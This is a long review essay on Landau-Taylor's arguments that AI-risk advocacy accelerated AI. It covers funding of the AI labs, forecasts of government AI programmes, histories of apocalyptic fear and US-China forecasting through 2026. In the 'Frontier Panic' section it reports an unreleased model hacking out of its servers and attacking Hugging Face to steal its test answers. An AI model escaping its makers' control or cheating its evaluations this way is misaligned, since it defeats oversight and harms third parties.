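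Two other replies dispute what the campaigners want. One commenter wrote that few policy organisations are working towards a pause. They more often seek transparency, government money for safety research, groundwork for international agreements and slower AI development in China. The other reply came from an organiser at PauseAI, which does campaign for a pause. The organiser complained that Landau-Taylor had not attended the group's open meetings or joined its online forum, and inferred that he was untrustworthy. This is unfair, because the essay says little about PauseAI. But the organiser also made a good argument that a treaty to pause AI would need monitoring, governments that believe in it, and voters who understand the issue and can make themselves heard over company lobbyists. Campaigning for a pause therefore means building some of the competence that Landau-Taylor wants.

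### Who paid for the AI companies

Landau-Taylor's main evidence that advocacy backfires is the history of the leading AI companies. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn also invested early. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI. Months later, they helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. In 2021 the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which soon received $500 million from FTX.

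These links are well documented. Remmelt (2023) had listed most of them 18 months earlier in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* on the EA Forum, citing Wired on DeepMind, Open Philanthropy's own page on the OpenAI grant and a Bloomberg report on FTX's stake in Anthropic. Karnofsky confirmed the grant and the board seat in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Landau-Taylor exaggerates when he writes that the household of Karnofsky and his wife, Daniela Amodei, "controls" Anthropic, since she is one of several founders and her brother is the chief executive.

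He also reports that Open Philanthropy gave $10.5 million in 2023 to the RAND Corporation, a think tank close to the US security establishment. The grant terms he quotes let RAND's president, the longtime effective altruist Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money. The grant was for work on AI governance, so it is evidence that the movement had influence in Washington, but not that it sped up AI.

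In a comment under Remmelt's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that people with EA or longtermist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, while the money had made hardly any difference. Others he spoke to thought the effect of these people was smaller. His guess fits Landau-Taylor's claim, which gets less attention than the investments, that EA leaders invited the heads of AI labs to speak and recruit at the movement's conferences from 2015 to 2022.

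Greenblatt nevertheless thought the OpenAI grant was probably the best Open Philanthropy had made, because the board seat gave it influence. He wrote that speeding up the race by 0.001% to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment would be "an amazingly good trade", though he believed the real speed-up was much larger. Another commenter, NickLaing, was inclined to think that even a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the 5% increase in focus. Karnofsky told Patel that faster progress is bad, all else being equal, but would not accept that OpenAI had been a force for harm.

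That influence seems to have had modest results. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had already secured for alignment over four years, and one commenter took this as a sign that the grant had worked. Will Aldred pointed out that the computing power used for training was growing by a factor of about 4.2 each year. At that rate, a fifth of the 2023 level would be less than a thousandth of the 2027 level. Helen Toner, who had taken over Karnofsky's board seat, joined the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and then left the board.

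Landau-Taylor asks who has accelerated AI more than its opponents. Google is one candidate, since its researchers published the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. His history shows that AI risk advocates strongly influenced which companies led the race. It is much less certain that they also started the race or brought it forward by many years. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, condemns EA's entanglement with Anthropic but still thinks, with great uncertainty, that EA has probably done more good than harm on extinction risk from AI.

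However, the advocates cannot claim to have been surprised. Landau-Taylor recalls asking two leading rationalists in 2013, one of them the head of MIRI, why their awareness campaign would help when it might inspire people to build the AI they feared. Both agreed that this could happen, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the risk. He admits that he got the details wrong, because he had imagined a race between nations and the actual race was between American companies.

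### The claim to govern better

Delay might still make sense if it gave AI risk advocates time to gain power and they then governed AI better than anyone else would. Landau-Taylor thinks they are good at gaining power. Open Philanthropy directed about $15 million in 2024 to small AI policy groups, which offer activists a steady career. But he sees no programme they agree on. Some want laws requiring AI models to pass safety tests, while others call such tests "safetywashing" because the tests have no bearing on superintelligence. Some want export controls to keep the West ahead of China, while others want a treaty.

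They would then have to rely on being better people or better thinkers. Rationalists once had a reason to believe they were. Yudkowsky's followers set up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) to develop and teach techniques for thinking well, and hoped the training would make them extremely competent at everything, including government. Landau-Taylor says that the training did not achieve this, and that by about 2017 the movement had given up the idea and CFAR's original believers had left. He gives no measurements of what CFAR's students gained. He credits the rationalists with changing their minds when the evidence went against them.

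Effective altruists had a different reason. They believed they were unusually willing to work for humanity rather than for themselves. They called this quality "alignment", but in practice the word came to mean loyalty to the movement's doctrine and to one another. Landau-Taylor writes that Bankman-Fried's arrest ended that belief and left them with a healthier opinion of themselves, about as high as other political factions have of themselves.

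This refutes the idea that either group has a special right to rule. But an official who has studied a danger for ten years may handle it better than one who hasn't, without being wiser or kinder. Landau-Taylor himself wants bureaucrats who can understand the fields they regulate, and AI policy groups are one place where such people learn.

### Whether Washington would build it instead

Landau-Taylor's most specific prediction is that the US government will develop AI for the military if advocates persuade it that AI is the key to humanity's future and too dangerous for private companies. He writes that the government has done this with every powerful technology for a hundred years. The same researchers would do the same work in government laboratories while repeating "platitudes" about safety.

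According to one reader on Pace's thread, fear of this had kept most advocates away from government until two or three years earlier. Another thought AI might be safer with soldiers than with entrepreneurs, because soldiers are used to adversaries and less attracted to the idea of machines replacing people. A third compared about $0.1 billion a year of spending on AI safety with $200 billion on making AI more capable. A worried government could multiply the safety spending many times, but the spending on capabilities already rivalled a large part of the military budget. The extra safety money would help only if it went to research relevant to superintelligence, and Landau-Taylor expects platitudes instead.

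Landau-Taylor makes this forecast despite his strong distrust of forecasts, and he has a partial defence. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no earlier cases from which to estimate a date, while the US government has dealt with many new technologies and has habits that an observer can study. His forecast of decline is harder to defend. His own theory is that institutions decay slowly and then recover in "brief sharp spikes", so he would need to know that no spike is due before 2032. He ranks three presidents and declines to argue further, which is less evidence than he demands from people who forecast AI.

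His rule about technology also does not fit every case. He compares AI risk advocates to the environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to more coal-burning plants. In that example, the government kept its nuclear weapons, but regulation and public opposition did hold back the civilian industry. A frightened government may restrict private development of a technology while pursuing it for its own use. Advocates would then get some of the delay they asked for, along with a military programme they did not want.

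### Events up to December 2026

AI has since advanced much faster than the essay's tone would suggest. In September 2026, according to Live Science, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. He found that AI experts had expected too little progress but had done better than the public and professional forecasters, so knowledge of the field evidently helped. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. These were short-range forecasts, however, and the dates for superintelligence remain unsettled. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, which publishes such dates, began its first update of 2026 by reminding readers that it had promised to revise them in both directions. Landau-Taylor can still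 say that nobody has a reliable date, but it has become much harder to say that superintelligence is no likelier this decade than in any other.

The US government has not taken over AI research. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, making it a small customer by their standards. Regulation has been light and has come from the states. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as The Paypers described in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These laws are close to what the commenter on Pace's thread said policy groups wanted. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar responded to the danger with a bill to ban superintelligence, which has not become law. None of this refutes Landau-Taylor, whose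 prediction was about what a government would do once it was convinced. So far, though, the politicians most alarmed by AI have asked the government to ban superintelligence rather than develop it as a weapon.

Some companies have also held models back. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic's leaders were alarmed by their Mythos model's ability to defeat cybersecurity. In April 2026 they gave it only to selected organisations, so that these could secure their software first, and in June they released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards. This two-month delay had the kind of definite use that Landau-Taylor said nobody could describe. In September OpenAI shelved a model that had done badly in alignment tests, Reuters reported, but it released a successor in November. Delays this short can give companies time to fix known faults, but they do little for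 research that may need decades.

The Center for AI Safety, the first group on Landau-Taylor's list of lobbyists, organised a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also object that in February it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. This fits Landau-Taylor's account of a movement that helped create companies and came to regret it. He also wrote that the movement cannot keep its members in line. The statement was a public attempt to discipline the company that had grown most directly out of the movement, but it gave the signers no power over what Anthropic builds.

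## Philanthropy, apocalyptic belief and China: essays of 2025 and 2026

Landau-Taylor criticized the AI risk advocates' strategy but largely did not challenge their technical beliefs. In two later essays for Palladium, he asked why people take up such causes and why so many expect technology to end the world. Two other contributors, Stephanie Wakefield and Farrell Gregory, wrote in 2026 about the fear of AI and American forecasts about China.

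*Why the New Leisure Class Enjoys Activism and Philanthropy* (2025) revives Thorstein Veblen's 1899 theory that a leisure class shows its superiority through accomplishments that other people lack the time, money or energy to match. Aristocrats once did this by governing, making war and paying for churches and artists, and Landau-Taylor thinks activism and philanthropy now serve the same purpose. The theory fits EA only in part. It describes people who run foundations better than people who earn to give, because the latter stay in the kind of paid work that Veblen's aristocrats avoided. A donor who wants status may also still choose a good cause.

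### A century of expected catastrophes

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, Landau-Taylor claims that since the First World War, Western society has expected technology to destroy civilisation, though the technology it fears keeps changing. He finds almost no earlier examples of this belief. Christian millenarians expected Christ, rather than a machine, to bring a permanent utopia. Benjamin Franklin watched early hot-air balloons and hoped that air power would persuade kings to give up war. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public hardly noticed.

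The war of 1914–18 killed about the same share of people as the Seven Years' War or the Napoleonic Wars. Landau-Taylor argues that it was a worse shock because many Europeans believed humanity had outgrown such wars. They reasoned correctly that weapons would keep getting more destructive, and concluded that the next war would end civilisation. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, gave the British parliament this warning in 1932 and blamed aircraft above all. The Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Landau-Taylor estimates that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Civilisation survived, but the pessimists felt vindicated, and after 1945 they began to name particular technologies that would end it within their lifetimes.

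| Feared cause | When the fear spread | Why it came to nothing, in Landau-Taylor's account |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons, especially bombers | After 1918 | The war came, but the bombed cities recovered |
| Radioactive fallout | 1950s | Weather spreads fallout too unevenly to cover the Earth |
| Nuclear winter | 1980s | Smoke from real fires did not behave as the models predicted |
| Overpopulation | After 1968 | Food became more abundant |
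| Exhausted resources | After 1972 | Metals, minerals and fuels became more abundant |
| Pollution | After 1972 | Industry developed filters and treatment, and governments required them |
| Global warming | Late 1980s onwards | Coastal cities did not flood on the predicted dates |

These fears spread in much the same way. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. For example, radioactive cobalt spread over the whole Earth would kill everyone outside a shelter. Some of them also describe how the disaster could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they state carefully. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. The public waits twenty or thirty years for the catastrophe and then loses interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument. If the wait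 for an AI catastrophe began with ChatGPT in 2022, interest should fade between 2042 and 2052.

Landau-Taylor attributes the pattern to a demand for apocalyptic scenarios. He argues that the two world wars destroyed the belief in steady progress and convinced people that it is human nature to destroy ourselves with technology, so they look for a scenario that fits. When one mechanism fails, they adopt another. He notes that Paul Ehrlich, who popularised the fear of overpopulation in 1968, later helped organise the nuclear winter campaign.

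Landau-Taylor finds the usual leap from "possible" to "soon" in writing about AI. Ajeya Cotra's long 2020 report on the arrival of transformative AI assumed what it called a "relatively unrealistic path" because that was simpler to analyse. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to explain that the year in the title of their widely read scenario, *AI 2027*, was only their most likely single year for AGI, and that their medians ranged from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor had earlier complained about relying on technologists' intuitions, and he now adds the view of the forecasting scholars Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock that predictions of such an event are not informative, even in large collections like Katja Grace's.

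He writes that industrial technology may destroy civilisation one day and that we are surely closer to that day than people were in 1918, but that we cannot tell from this whether to worry about the next five years or the next five hundred. He does not say that AI is safe or that superintelligence is impossible. He wants people to examine each prediction on its technical merits and, because stories of doom have such a large audience, to reject any argument with a missing step. He adds that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to ending civilisation, but gives no technical argument for that.

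### How much past failures count

Rationalists usually respond to this kind of history by arguing that each danger has to be judged on its own evidence. Landau-Taylor agrees in principle, so they disagree about how much the historical record should influence someone who is still undecided.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough answer. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, and you began with no idea how likely it was, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(*n* + 2). The seven fears in the table give 1/9, or 11%. Grouping them into three (weapons before 1945, nuclear war and industry) gives 20%. Adding to the original seven five scares that Landau-Taylor says never gripped the public, including engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanotechnology, gives 7%. The result depends heavily on how you count, but even 7% would be an alarming chance of losing civilisation.

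The trials are also weaker evidence than they look. Nuclear winter was predicted to follow a nuclear war, and no such war has taken place. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving pollution, but he also reports that most wealthy countries made companies clean up in the 1970s. Fear of pollution was one reason governments acted, so the warnings may look like false alarms because people heeded them. The table could also never list a prediction of human extinction as correct, because nobody would be left to record it.

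AI might also differ from the earlier cases in how it does harm. If *w* is the probability that it is the same kind of case, and *q* is the risk you would assign from the arguments about AI alone, your overall estimate is *w*/9 + (1 − *w*)*q*. If *q* is 30%, a *w* of 50% lowers the estimate to about 21%, and a *w* of 20% lowers it to about 26%.

There are good reasons to keep *w* low. Shortages and smog build up slowly enough for people to respond, and bombs leave survivors who can rebuild. Yudkowsky fears an opponent that would counter people's responses, and thinks its makers must succeed at the first attempt. If he is right, neither safeguard applies to AI. The fear of AI may also have a different history. Evan Zimmerman, in an August 2026 essay for Palladium, finds inventions that escape their makers in legends from many cultures, including the golem, a man made of mud who runs out of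 control. Most of these legends end in the ruin of an inventor or a town rather than of civilisation, so they do not refute Landau-Taylor's dating. But they suggest that people feared losing control of their creations long before 1914, whether or not they had good grounds.

Landau-Taylor's history weakens the case for believing in the danger more for people who believe in it mainly because so many respectable people do than for people who have other reasons. Suppose the arguments alone convince you that there is a 5% chance of catastrophe, and you think a public outcry is ten times as likely when a danger is real. Hearing the outcry should then raise your estimate to about 34%. If Landau-Taylor is right that society produces an outcry whether or not a danger is real, the outcry is not evidence, and your estimate should return to 5% but go no lower.

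The record should also make people cautious about dates, because in most of these cases the intellectuals were right that a disaster was possible in principle but wrong that it was near. That is a reason to discount an expert's feeling that AGI is close, but a weaker reason to discount measured progress. Landau-Taylor complains that careful writers speak only of scenarios and so are never proved wrong. This is unfair to *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* was published with its writers' median forecasts, which readers can hold against them if 2032 passes without AGI.

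### From climate to AI

Wakefield's *Frontier Panic*, which Palladium published on 30 July 2026, argues that AI has replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet and has inherited its vocabulary. The Earth scientist Johan Rockström had proposed planetary boundaries that marked out a "safe operating space for humanity", and AI companies now define capability thresholds beyond which a model needs special safeguards. In both cases, Wakefield writes, experts warn of catastrophe beyond a line and gain authority by keeping everyone else from crossing it. Wakefield places Yudkowsky "at the center" of the new apocalypticism and says Anthropic has done the most to present advanced models as something like an atomic bomb. Wakefield worries that fear and control will stifle a period of invention.

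The essay's evidence includes a papal encyclical, videos by Senator Bernie Sanders and protests against data centres, which show that fear of AI has spread but not that it has displaced fear for the climate. Wakefield also likens stories of rogue AI to the drowned cities that climate activists imagined. Yet the essay opens with a real incident from that July, in which an unreleased OpenAI model hacked its way out of the company's servers and attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to its own test. The incident was far less serious than human extinction, but advocates had warned of machines that would escape their makers' control to reach a goal.

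Wakefield's explanation differs from Landau-Taylor's. *Frontier Panic* argues that the climate fears of the 2010s were partly shock at living inside a worldwide digital network, projected onto the biosphere, and that AI has now turned that anxiety towards "its actual referent", the technology driving the change. If so, people are now anxious about the right thing, which makes the word "panic" harder to justify.

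### Forecasting China

In *Rationalism and Divergent Sinomodernity*, published in Palladium on 6 October 2026, Gregory asks why Americans who forecast AI capabilities misread China. The title links the error to rationalism and suggests that China is becoming modern in its own way. Other critics, including some in the rationalist community, have disputed several American beliefs about China and AI, which can be partly tested against the events of 2026.

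One belief was that China's leaders feared AI and might therefore agree to stop. The LessWrong post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collected failed predictions by prominent members of the community and asked why a movement that prizes updating on evidence had held no one accountable for them. A follow-up comment said the narrow failed prediction was "the ccp is scared of AI" and complained that the replies were defensive.

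By late 2026, Chinese authorities were voicing some of the expected fear, but they had not drawn the expected conclusion. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, however. Some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. A few days later, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short record of their meeting added little detail. Meanwhile, the Chinese company Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

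A second belief was that China would stay behind. *AI 2027* imagines an arms race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. Not everyone in the community agreed. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published within days of the scenario, predicted fiercer competition and a "more impressive/scary" China. That forecast proved to be a good one. In August 2026, Daniel Francis, who runs an AI company that serves police forces, reported in Palladium that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had performed about as well on benchmarks as Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot also gave the model away for others to run on their own machines. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would match Fable on a composite index of capability by March 2027.

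Chinese models score nearly as well as American ones on benchmarks, but this may make China look more independent than it is. Francis writes that, according to a leading theory, Chinese companies train their models on the answers of better American models, which is much cheaper than training from scratch. A company that relied on this method could stay close behind its American rivals but would struggle to overtake them. By December 2026 the best Chinese open models were still some months behind the leading American models.

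It is less clear what Chinese companies and officials want from AI. Jacquesthibs has the impression that the companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) places Chinese AI within a longer history of treating science as a means of development and state-building. A government with that outlook would have reason to spread AI through its economy and to worry about accidents, even if it didn't believe that everything depends on who builds a superintelligence first.

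Many Americans do believe that. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that Washington's whole strategy assumes the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage, and questions that assumption. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes two beliefs that support it: that transformative AI is about two years off and that its effects will spread almost at once. The newsletter notes that Anthropic's critical date has moved from 2026 to 2028 and jokes that AGI is "always two years away from being two years away". If armies and industries take a decade to absorb a new system, a lead of a few months matters little. Rapid spread would be more plausible if AI could quickly improve itself and do the work of installing itself.

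Palladium has published a writer who holds the same belief. Francis thinks the first country whose AI can reliably improve itself may gain a permanent decisive advantage, and proposes that the US government help pay for the strongest models and keep their full capabilities for itself and its partners. He expects public fear of AI and of China to make the spending easy to justify. His proposal is close to the military programme that Landau-Taylor had warned the advocates they would bring about.

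In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, a LessWrong post of 1 December, Nardo (2026) offers an explanation for the community's mistakes that does not depend on any theory of China. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was mostly right about technology, including the development of chatbots into agents and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but mostly wrong about politics, geopolitics and culture. Nardo says that forecasters did well on capabilities by taking steady trends on graphs seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction, and that such methods either cannot be applied to politics or give wrong answers there. This would explain errors about American as well as Chinese politics. A critic who blames rationalism in particular would need to show that China specialists did better on the same questions.
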